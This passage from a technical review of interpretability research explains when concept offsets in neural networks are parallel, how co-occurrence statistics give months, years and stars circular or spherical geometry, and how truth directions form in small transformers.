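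While $g$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $k$. Shape grows 25 times as fast as the interaction, so the ratio of interaction to shape drops towards zero and parallelism approaches 1. Once $g$ is large, its growth rate falls to $k/g$, so it increases only as $\sqrt{kt}$. The ratio then rises to $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$.

Suppose the shape part starts with strength 0.01 and the hidden layer starts with the same ratio as the inputs, which is roughly true when the first weights are random. In the table, one unit of time is how long the shape part takes to reach strength 1.

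| Training time | Shape's share of the loss still left | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.993 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.997 |
| 35 | 5% | 0.87 |
| 190 | 2% | 0.73 |
| 2,900 | 0.5% | 0.68 |

The offsets separate again after time 3, as the network learns how the effect of shape depends on colour. A researcher who stopped at time 3 would miss this and conclude that shape has a perfectly linear representation.

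The height of the peak depends on the starting weights. If shape starts at strength 1 instead of 0.01, parallelism never exceeds 0.85, and with very large starting weights it barely rises above its final value. Very small starting weights bring parallelism arbitrarily close to 1 and keep it there longer, though that time grows only logarithmically as the weights shrink. In the example, starting 10,000 times smaller nearly triples the time spent above 0.95. For any fixed length of training, sufficiently small starting weights therefore give near-perfect parallelism at the end, even though it would fall to 0.67 with further training.

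Two of the assumptions affect this curve directly. One is that the theory penalises large weights only in the output layer. Most of the late growth comes from this penalty, because longer hidden vectors allow smaller output weights. If the penalty also covered the first layer, as weight decay usually does, growth would stop at a finite strength and parallelism would end above 0.67. A strong enough penalty would prevent the network from learning the interaction.

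The theory also assumes that the output layer is always optimal for the current hidden vectors. Yang, Saxe and Latham compared this with ordinary training, in which both layers learn at the same rate. In the idealised version, parallelism peaked early, and the two curves converged only later. They conclude that the assumption is useful for later training but does not accurately describe the earliest phase. The overshoot may therefore be weaker in ordinary training than the table suggests.

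### More layers

With $L$ hidden layers that grow at matching rates, the final ratio in the last one is

$$r_L=r_x^{1/(L+1)}\;r_y^{L/(L+1)}.$$

More layers give more weight to the targets. In the example, final parallelism is 0.67 with one hidden layer, 0.70 with three and 0.71 with nine, approaching the targets' value of 0.72. Depth raises parallelism here only because the targets' offsets are more parallel than the inputs'. If the inputs' offsets were more parallel than the targets', adding layers would lower the final parallelism.

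The same calculation gives the parallelism of each layer within one network. Parallelism changes steadily from its value at the inputs to its value at the last hidden layer, so it cannot peak in a middle layer. This fits poorly with evidence that language models tend to have their clearest linear structure in the middle layers, although most of that evidence comes from probes and steering rather than measurements of parallelism.

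### What parallelism means for a probe

Parallelism matters in practice because it affects whether a probe works in a new context. Suppose a researcher has only red objects and uses their mean difference as a probe for shape. She then applies it to blue objects, with the threshold halfway between the blue cubes and blue spheres. If the probe's scores are roughly Gaussian, its error rate is

$$P(\text{error})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\times\text{parallelism}\right),$$

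where $v_{\text{blue}}$ is the offset for blue objects, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores within each blue class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the blue offset is four times as long as $\sigma$, a parallelism of 1 gives 2% errors and a parallelism of 0.67 gives 9%. At zero the probe is guessing. At −0.5 it is wrong 84% of the time, because it has the direction backwards.

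Low parallelism can therefore be harmless if the classes are far apart, but a probe will perform poorly on heavily overlapping classes even when parallelism is high. The formula assumes a mean-difference probe. For a logistic probe, the relevant cosine is between the probe's own direction and the blue offset.

### What a nonlinear function does to parallel offsets

Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose two neurons compute $s+c$ and $s-c$. Changing a sphere to a cube raises both values by 2, so the offset is (2, 2) for both red and blue objects, and parallelism is 1. After ReLU, the first neuron's value depends on shape only for red objects, and the second's only for blue ones. The offsets become (2, 0) for red and (0, 2) for blue, and parallelism falls to zero.

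Yang, Saxe and Latham prove a general version of this law for infinitely wide layers whose neurons all follow the same Gaussian distribution. In these layers, applying the activation function multiplies parallelism by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, and erf, an S-shaped function. They conjecture that the law holds for a wider family of activation functions.

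The law applies to an average over very many similar neurons, so a particular trained layer can violate it. For example, nothing prevents training from producing one neuron that carries shape and is always positive, and another that carries the interaction and is always negative. ReLU would then delete the interaction and raise parallelism to 1.

The choice of activation function also changes where training ends. With erf, the result stays close to the linear formula, while with ReLU it depends much more on the inputs and less on the targets. Targets without an interaction guarantee perfect parallelism in a linear network, but in a ReLU network they do so only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the shape part. Yang, Saxe and Latham conjecture, without testing it, that this may be why ReLU-like functions work well for next-token prediction, where nobody can design clean targets.

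### From ResNets to Gemma 4

The most controlled tests use small ResNets, image networks whose layers add their updates to a running vector as transformers do. The images come from 3dshapes, a collection of computer-drawn objects in a room. The researchers used red and blue cubes and spheres, let the background, size and orientation vary, and added a chosen amount of interaction to the targets. Averaged over 20 training runs per setting, the results agreed with three predictions:

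- larger starting weights lowered the highest parallelism reached during training,
- networks with more layers ended with higher parallelism,
- within an eight-block network, later layers had higher parallelism than earlier ones.

These networks have many layers and use ReLU and AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay, so they violate several of the theory's assumptions. Because the researchers varied the starting weights and depth, the experiments show that both affect parallelism in the predicted direction. But the agreement is only qualitative, and the researchers built the task to match the theory's four classes.

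The tests in pretrained models concern the law about nonlinear functions. DINOv3 is a large image transformer with 24 blocks, each containing a small network with a GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The researchers replaced the GELU with the identity function, one block at a time, and measured the parallelism of shape in that block's output. Parallelism rose or stayed the same in every case.

For language, the researchers used Gemma 4 E2B, an open model with 35 blocks. They studied 18 bilingual concepts, such as English–Spanish, with 80 word pairs each, including "water"/"agua" and "moon"/"luna". The model processed each word separately. They changed only the last block and measured the final residual stream. A concept's parallelism was the average cosine over all 3,160 pairs of offsets.

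For each concept, they also trained a logistic probe on 40 pairs to tell the two languages apart, then tested it on the other 40.

| Average over 18 concepts | Original model | Without the last GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Parallelism rose for all 18 concepts. Accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17 and fell for French–Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%. Each test contained 80 words, so this drop was one word, and the average gain was less than one word per concept.

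All 18 concepts moved in the predicted direction, which is more impressive than the size of the effect. The concepts aren't independent, because 15 of them have English on one side and all 18 depend on the same change to the same block. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from 18 independent concepts, which would all move that way by chance less than once in 200,000 tries. The experiment provides good evidence that this change makes translation offsets in Gemma more parallel, but much weaker evidence for a general law.

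It is also unclear whether the attenuation law explains the effect. The law compares the same neurons before and after a nonlinear function, whereas the experiment compares two versions of the residual stream after the block has added its update. Replacing GELU with the identity preserves negative values, most of which GELU suppresses, so it may also change the size of the update. If the update contains a language direction, making it larger could raise parallelism by itself. One useful control would replace the GELU with another nonlinear function and match the size of the update, and another would delete the update. The description of the Gemma experiment includes neither.

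Gemma's block also differs from the layer in the proof. It is gated, meaning one set of neurons controls how much of another set's output passes through, and the researchers made only the nonlinear part of the gate linear. There is no numerical prediction for such a block, so 0.242 can't confirm or refute the theory.

A researcher who only wants to read a concept could run the altered model alongside the original, but the gain would be small, about one percentage point. Yang, Saxe and Latham also propose the method for finding steering vectors, but the Gemma experiment tests only probes.

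### Concepts as principal components

The theory starts with two concepts the researcher has chosen, whereas Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from the text and ask which concepts a model would learn from it, and in what order. They build a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the word follows that context anywhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average, then split the table into principal components by singular value decomposition. Each component places words and contexts on a scale from negative to positive and has a strength $\sigma$.

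A table of four words, "dog", "trout", "oak" and "tulip", shows how this produces concepts. In the table, either animal can follow four of the contexts, either plant can follow another four, and each word can also follow one context that no other word can. The strongest component separates animals from plants, with $\sigma=3$. Two weaker components separate "dog" from "trout" and "oak" from "tulip", each with $\sigma=1$. The broad distinction is stronger because more contexts depend on it.

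Zhao and Thrampoulidis then let training move the word and context vectors freely, as Jiang and colleagues did. With a squared-error loss instead of the usual one, the problem becomes the two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues had solved. From small starting values, each component stays near zero and then rises sharply to full strength at a time proportional to $1/\sigma$. In the example, the model would take three times as long to separate "dog" from "trout" as to separate animals from plants.

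The overshoot in parallelism has the same cause, because the shared part of a concept is a strong component and the exceptions that later make the offsets less parallel are weaker components.

A two-layer transformer trained with the usual loss on sentences about organisms followed this order. It separated animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer categories, such as "lives in water", between epochs 40 and 200. In larger samples of children's stories and Wikipedia text, individual components mostly had no clear meaning, but words with the same pattern of signs on the top five to seven components formed recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names. A familiar concept may therefore combine several components that the model learns at different times, so there may be no single time at which it learns the concept.

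The check in GPT-2 is much weaker. The full table for its training data would have required too much compute, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis took the components from the model's own output vectors. They again found interpretable groups of words, but this can't show that the components match the training data or that GPT-2 learned them in order of strength. Their theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, and GPT-2 has far fewer.

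### Evidence from training runs

Testing the order of learning requires snapshots from the training of a real language model. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used 19 snapshots each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, from step 1 to step 143,000, to follow 12 properties of words, including part of speech, grammatical role, named-entity type and word frequency.

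At each snapshot they trained linear probes and asked whether the prediction loss was sensitive to the directions the probes had found. To do this, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which shows how a small change in each direction would affect the loss. They then calculated what share of the squared gradient lies in the probe's subspace and compared it with the share expected for a random subspace of the same size. Their measure, *Concept Energy*, is

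$$\log_2\frac{\text{share for the real probe}}{\text{share expected by chance}}-\log_2\frac{\text{share for the control probe}}{\text{share expected by chance}}.$$

The control probe is trained on random labels, with each word always given the same label, as in Hewitt and Liang's selectivity test. If the real probe's subspace holds eight times the chance share and the control's holds twice the chance share, Concept Energy is 3 − 1 = 2.

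Concept Energy stayed near zero for the first 32 training steps, then peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 for most of the grammatical and semantic properties. Wang and colleagues compared the timing of the first clear peak with that of the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity. The peak preceded the rise for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and for 9 in the larger one. These counts fell to 8 and 7 when they used the highest peak instead, and to 4 in both models when they used the point at which half the total energy had accumulated. The claim that energy comes before selectivity therefore depends heavily on how the timing of energy is defined, and using the first peak favours the claim.

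In Pythia-410M, probes for whether the upcoming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around training step 300, while the model's grammatical choices improved fastest around step 1,400. A readable direction can thus exist well before it has much visible effect on what the model writes.

About 45% of the energy curves had more than one peak. This doesn't fit easily with a theory in which the model learns each component once, in a single sharp step. But Concept Energy is a share of the total gradient, so a later peak can also appear because the rest of the gradient has shrunk. Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy doesn't show whether the model relies on a concept.

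The study's results are consistent with learning in stages, but they don't test either theory directly. The study didn't compare when a concept is learned with how strong its components are in the data, and it measured the sensitivity of the loss rather than how parallel the offsets are.

### How much carried over

The attenuation law reached the second of the four levels in Gemma 4 by correctly predicting the direction of an effect. The effects of depth and starting weights have also gone in the predicted direction, but only in small image networks trained for these tests. No test has compared the predicted size of an effect with its measured size in a language model.

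The central mechanism, in which a network learns the shared part of a concept first and its exceptions later, has not been tested in language models. The public Pythia snapshots would allow a direct test. If the mechanism holds, the parallelism of word pairs should rise early in training, peak, and then slowly decline as the model learns the exceptions. The decline should be largest for concepts whose words behave least consistently across contexts.

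## Word co-occurrence theories and the shapes of months, years and places

Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive concepts from a table of which words follow which contexts. An older line of theory uses a simpler table of how often two words appear near each other. Word-vector algorithms learn only from these counts, so a researcher can use the counts from a corpus to calculate roughly which vectors training would produce. The calculation predicts parallel offsets and other shapes, such as a circle for the months. Several of these shapes also appear in language models.

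### Word vectors as a compressed table

Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear within a few words of each other. If words appeared independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures the departure from independence:

$$\text{PMI}_{ij}=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The word2vec algorithm raises the inner product of two words' vectors when the words appear together and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that, with enough dimensions, the inner products with the lowest error equal the PMI plus a constant. Training therefore factorises the PMI table, finding vectors whose inner products match its entries up to that constant.

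Real word vectors have far too few dimensions to reproduce every entry. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues gave a reason why a few hundred might be nearly enough. In their model of text, each word depends on a slowly drifting topic vector. If the word vectors spread evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is then roughly proportional to the inner product of their vectors. This left open which compressed version of the table word2vec learns. It can't be the ordinary least-squares fit, because that produces much worse vectors. Words that never appear together have a PMI of minus infinity, so a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on rare pairs.

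Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close relative of word2vec exactly. They replaced the training error with the first terms of its Taylor series, gave each word a single vector and chose weights that reduce the influence of frequent pairs. Training then amounts to a least-squares fit to a different table:

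$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

If two words appear together three times as often as chance would predict, $M$ is 1 and the PMI is 1.10. If they never appear together, $M$ is −2, so these pairs no longer dominate the fit.

The best fit in $d$ dimensions uses the $d$ strongest *eigenvectors* of $M$. An eigenvector assigns one number to each word, and multiplying it by $M$ scales all of those numbers by the same factor $\lambda$, called its eigenvalue. In the fit, a word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its number times $\sqrt\lambda$. When the word vectors start very small, training learns the strongest eigenvectors first, as in the theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis. On Wikipedia, the three strongest correspond to biography, government and geography.

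Karkada and colleagues compared several methods on a standard analogy test, using 10,000 words, 200 dimensions and 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

| Method | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Solvable version, trained | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of $M$ | 66.3% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

They also examined the offsets within categories of about 30 word pairs, such as "went" and "going". The offsets behaved like one shared vector plus random noise. A few strong patterns supply most of the shared vector, while later patterns add mostly noise, so the ratio of signal to noise rises during training and then falls. Yang, Saxe and Latham derived a similar rise and fall for parallelism. Analogy accuracy doesn't have to fall too, because the words also move further apart, so fewer wrong answers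 are near the right one.

Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why analogous word pairs share an offset vector. They describe each word by yes-or-no attributes. In a simple version of the model, each attribute multiplies two words' co-occurrence by $1+s$ if they share its value and by $1-s$ if they differ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each attribute contributes its own pattern. The vectors for "king" and "queen" then differ only in the gender coordinate, by the same amount as "man" and "woman", so the offsets are exactly parallel. This explanation derives the parallel offsets from co-occurrence statistics in the text, whereas Jiang and colleagues derive them from matched log-odds and gradient descent.

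*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) presents a related theory, which assumes that two words co-occur less often the farther apart they are in a taxonomy. Under this assumption, adding dimensions captures progressively finer distinctions.

### How a calendar becomes a circle

The month has twelve possible values, unlike a yes-or-no attribute. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and February should co-occur as strongly as November and December.

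Four seasons are enough to see what follows. Suppose the table entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.2&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.2\\0.2&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.2&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are four patterns:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2,
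- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 = 0.8,
- (0, 1, 0, −1), also with eigenvalue 0.8,
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2.

The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average removes it. The next two patterns are a cosine and a sine wave that complete one cycle per year. Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by $\sqrt\lambda$ gives the coordinates.

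| Season | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

In the first two columns, the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The shape is a circle rather than an ellipse because the two waves have equal eigenvalues. The third column raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle.

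The order comes from the difference between 0.5 and 0.2. If every pair of seasons had the entry 0.4, the eigenvalues would be 2.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The seasons would form a regular tetrahedron, like the simplices that unrelated words produce, and no single plane would capture the most variation among them.

The same argument works for twelve months. Moving every month forward by one leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, and a shifted wave is still a combination of the same sine and cosine, so the eigenvectors have to be waves. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues because co-occurrence falls smoothly with the interval between months. The months therefore form a circle in two dimensions, and further dimensions add higher-frequency waves.

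The assumption holds fairly well. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested it on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. They replaced each entry in the month table with the average for its interval, which explained 87% of the variance in the original entries. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart in the leading plane, compared with 30 degrees for 12 evenly spaced points on a circle. Over the first four components, the average cosine between measured and predicted month vectors was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

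### Years and places

Years don't form a cycle as months do, so the waves have to fit an interval with two ends. The first component rises from the earliest years to the latest, and the second separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe. In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves with small kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they violate the assumption that all dates are alike.

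For places, the theory applies only if co-occurrence depends on distance on a map. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so the researchers calculated the patterns numerically from the distances between the states' centres. As on the timeline, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map.

This explains how a linear probe can read a date or a latitude from a curved arrangement. Dates increase linearly, and a sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the probe's squared error. With $r$ components, the bound shrinks as $1/r$ for a timeline but only as $1/\sqrt r$ for a map. They confirmed the $1/r$ rate for dates in word vectors for the years 1900–2020.

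### Removing the links between months

Word vectors can still place the months on a circle in the right order after the information about how often months appear together is deleted. Karkada and colleagues showed this with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and vectors with 1,000 dimensions. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table, setting every month–month entry to its value under independence. The inner products of the resulting month vectors closely matched the original entries, which the calculation had not used.

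The information was still present in how often the months appear with other words. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". The edit changed 144 of the 625 million entries. The vectors could have reproduced those 144 exceptions if they had as many dimensions as there are words, but with 1,000 dimensions they reproduce only the strongest patterns. The seasonal pattern is strong because so many words share it.

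This protection builds up quickly in an example with the four seasons. Suppose we set every entry among the seasons to zero and add helper words, each tied to one season and following the same 1, 0.5 and 0.2 rule with everything else. The seasons still form a circle in the strongest seasonal components. With one helper per season, the circle's radius is 67% of what it would be without the edit, rising to 92% with ten and 96% with 25.

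In the real data, ten well-chosen seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not, and this difference makes the explanation convincing. Karkada and colleagues note a similar earlier result, that word vectors can still complete analogies when trained without any sentence containing both words of a pair.

### Maps, timelines and circles in language models

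Researchers found most of these shapes in language models before anyone had a theory of them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places and dated entities through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the last token of each name and fitted a linear probe with a penalty on large weights to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. The place names covered the world, the United States and New York City. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that a comparison with nonlinear probes supported the conclusion that the models represent space linearly, and that Gurnee and Tegmark proposed that such models could count as world models. *More than Correlation* (2023) also read coordinates linearly from two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

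A linear probe can succeed even if the places or dates don't lie along straight lines. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused the same data, including 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020. It found that release dates follow a curve in Llama-2-7B, and that linear probes can predict several different functions of the date from this curve. The symmetry theory predicts this kind of curve and also weakens the case for a world model, because word vectors trained only on co-occurrence already show map-like patterns and contain dates that a probe can read.

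Karkada and colleagues tested their predictions on Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed a circle, the years formed an open curve, and the states showed patterns that varied slowly across the map. EmbeddingGemma, a model that produces one vector for a whole text, showed the same patterns for the states. The researchers call the agreement for months and years excellent, but they show it in plots without a score of fit. They also chose the map model's two parameters by eye and left out Gemma's strongest component for states, which mainly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest.

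Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles without choosing the concept in advance. They grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. The circles represented days of the week, months and years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and days of the week and months in Mistral 7B.

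Whether a circle counts as linear depends on which claim is meant. It lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, and two weighted sums give a point's position in that plane. But no single direction represents the season. The cosine coordinate in the example separates winter from summer but is 0 for both spring and autumn. The offset to the next season also varies. It is (−0.63, 0.63) from winter, (−0.63, −0.63) from spring, (0.63, −0.63) from summer and (0.63, 0.63) from autumn. These four offsets average exactly zero, so a difference in means finds no direction for "next season", even though a quarter-turn of the plane performs all four steps.

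Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated. For example, if the cosine coordinate of a season is 0.63, the sine coordinate must be 0. Latitude and longitude might be separable, in which case a map would be two one-dimensional features.

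They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. They conclude that the models use the circle to compute the answer. That conclusion may not extend to other cyclic tasks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) cite later work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model arranges cyclic concepts in a circle but does not use the circle for the calculation.

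Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the circle of weekdays is a continuous timeline, with Monday evening lying between Monday and Tuesday. At an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the activation at a weekday's name around the circle in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. Clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly small shifts. Moving the activation along the circle barely affected the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, whereas moving it along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

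So the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is compatible with the co-occurrence theory, which predicts the positions of the seven words but makes no prediction about the space between them.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the theory from calendar shifts to the symmetries described by any *group*, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. If a group leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the mathematics of that group determines the patterns, just as calendar shifts determined the waves.

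Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The transformations are transposition, which moves every note by the same interval, and inversion, which mirrors the notes and exchanges major and minor. Averaging the table over both transformations left 19 free numbers and explained 82% of its variance. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The predicted leading plane is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys are related, and the measured chord vectors matched it with an average cosine of 0.98.

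For stars and constellations, the transformations are rotations of the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models 188 celestial objects in prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear map from the leading components of the activations to positions on a sphere, and predicted each object's position with a map fitted without that object. In six of the seven models, the map explained up to 65–85% of the variance, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees, while a flat star chart did not fit.

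If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts *spherical harmonics*, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three slowest reproduce the sphere itself, and they should be followed by five faster ones, then seven faster still. Storan and colleagues found this order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine with the prediction was 0.92 for the set of three and 0.73 for the set of five, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. The result for the set of five is more impressive because the original study had reported only the sphere.

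The evidence that this structure comes from word counts is weaker. In the 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, the correlation between co-occurrence and closeness in the sky was 0.01. Storan and colleagues therefore tested 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the correlation was significant. In those four, the average cosine with the sphere was 0.55, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.32 for shuffled objects. But they measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between objects, and a table of exactly those cosines factorises into a perfect sphere, so part of the result follows from how they chose the books. The faster harmonics are a fairer test, and there the cosine was 0.39, barely above the 95th percentile of 0.35 for shuffled objects. In simulations, a corpus as small as theirs (131,000 tokens) typically gave a similarly blurred sphere, and one 32 to 64 times larger would have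 matched the model.

### What one vector per word leaves out

"May" is both a month and a verb, so its single word vector lies off the circle, and Karkada and colleagues had to exclude it when they calculated the components. In Gemma, "May" on its own stays out of place in every layer. In "The month of the year is May", it moves towards its place on the circle through the layers, which the theory does not explain.

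The prompt can also determine whether a shape is prominent. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich used prompts about an object's age or discovery, the sphere almost vanished from the eight leading components. The objects' names were the same, so fixed word statistics can't explain the difference. A prompt can even arrange familiar words in a new shape. Word counts also can't show whether a sentence is true, since "Paris is in France" and "France is in Paris" contain the same words.

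The theory also doesn't cover what a model does with the shape. gpt-oss-120b was the one model in which the sphere was hard to find. But when asked directly for coordinates and allowed to reason first, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree, so it must be able to get the positions from somewhere else.

### The level of transfer

The same shapes appear in pretrained models, where months form circles, years form open curves and states form maps. In most of the models tested, the harmonics also appear in the predicted order. The sizes of the components are less certain. The theory predicts their relative strengths in word vectors but not their absolute scale, and for Gemma the comparison relies on plots.

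The mechanism has good support in word vectors, where researchers edited the co-occurrence table and identified the words that preserved the circle. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment on a language model, which would mean training it on text in which the intervals between months no longer predict their co-occurrence. The shapes can't replace that experiment, because waves and harmonics appear whenever the similarity of two activations depends only on the distance between two dates or places, whatever made them similar. For Mistral Large 2, Storan and colleagues started from the similarities among the model's own activations, so their result shows that its geometry has the symmetry of the sky, but not that word counts caused that symmetry.

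## Small transformers trained on artificial data

A linear probe can often tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence is true. Word counts alone don't determine truth, so a toy model that explains this result has to combine the words of a sentence, as a transformer does. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with as few as one layer on artificial statements and worked out how a truth direction forms in them. Other researchers have trained small transformers on board games and puzzles, whose rules make it easier to tell what a network should represent.

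### Why predicting text might require truth

A model that learns to predict text has to reproduce both true and false statements, so it has no obvious reason to separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones (the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*). For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

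Their evidence comes from MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event had happened. Among about 71,000 event mentions with a definite label, 2.1% were false. Among pairs of mentions from the same article, both were false in 0.09%, about twice the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent.

These labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether its statements are true. The sentence "The army did not attack" therefore contributes a false event even if the sentence is true. The count shows that denied events cluster in certain articles, but it doesn't show that false claims do. The effect is also small. After one false mention, the chance that another mention in the same article is false rises from about 2% to about 4%.

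Each training sequence in the artificial data has four tokens, a subject and its answer followed by another subject and its answer, such as "France Paris Spain Madrid" for capital cities. With probability $\rho$ both answers are correct. Otherwise both are random draws from the $|A|$ possible answers.

Suppose a model has memorised every fact but ignores whether the first answer was correct. It should then give the correct second answer a probability of about $\rho$ and each wrong answer $(1-\rho)/|A|$. For a long list of answers, its average loss in bits is

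$$-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{|A|}.$$

A model that tracks truth is certain of the correct answer on true sequences and spreads its probability evenly on false ones, so its average loss is only $(1-\rho)\log_2|A|$. The difference is what the model gains from tracking truth:

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The gain is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. In the second case, most of the gain comes from the 1% of sequences that are false. On those, the model that doesn't use truth assigns the observed answer about 100 times too little probability, which raises its loss by 6.6 bits.

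The incentive is much stronger in the toy data than in the news articles. In the news articles, knowing whether one event mention is false provides about 0.0003 bits of information about another mention in the same article. If the two always agreed, as they do in the toy data, it would provide 0.15 bits. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a language model can combine many earlier statements and also use a writer's style, but the corpus supports only a weak version of it.

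### How memorised answers produce a truth direction

In the simplest version of the model, training changes only one matrix, $W$. Each token has an input vector $e$ and an output vector $u$, each position in the sequence has a vector $p$, and all of these are perpendicular to one another. Attention multiplies the vectors of all tokens so far by $W$, averages the results and adds the average to the activation. The model then scales the activation to length 1, a step similar to *layer normalisation* in language models.

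Training gives $W$ a simple structure. It turns a subject into the stored answer minus the subject, and it turns an answer into the reverse:

$$W e(\text{France})=u(\text{Paris})-e(\text{France}),\qquad W e(\text{Paris})=e(\text{France})-u(\text{Paris}).$$

(In the trained matrix each term has its own positive coefficient, which this example sets to 1, and there are further terms for the positions, which it leaves out.)

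After "France Paris", the two results cancel and attention adds nothing. After "France Rome", attention adds half of $u(\text{Paris})-e(\text{France})+e(\text{Italy})-u(\text{Rome})$, whose terms don't cancel. The activation at the answer also contains $e(\text{answer})$ and the position vector $p$, each of length 1.

| Sequence | Length before normalisation | Coordinate along $p$ before | Coordinate along $p$ after |
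|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Italy Rome | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| France Rome | 1.73 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Italy Paris | 1.73 | 1 | 0.58 |

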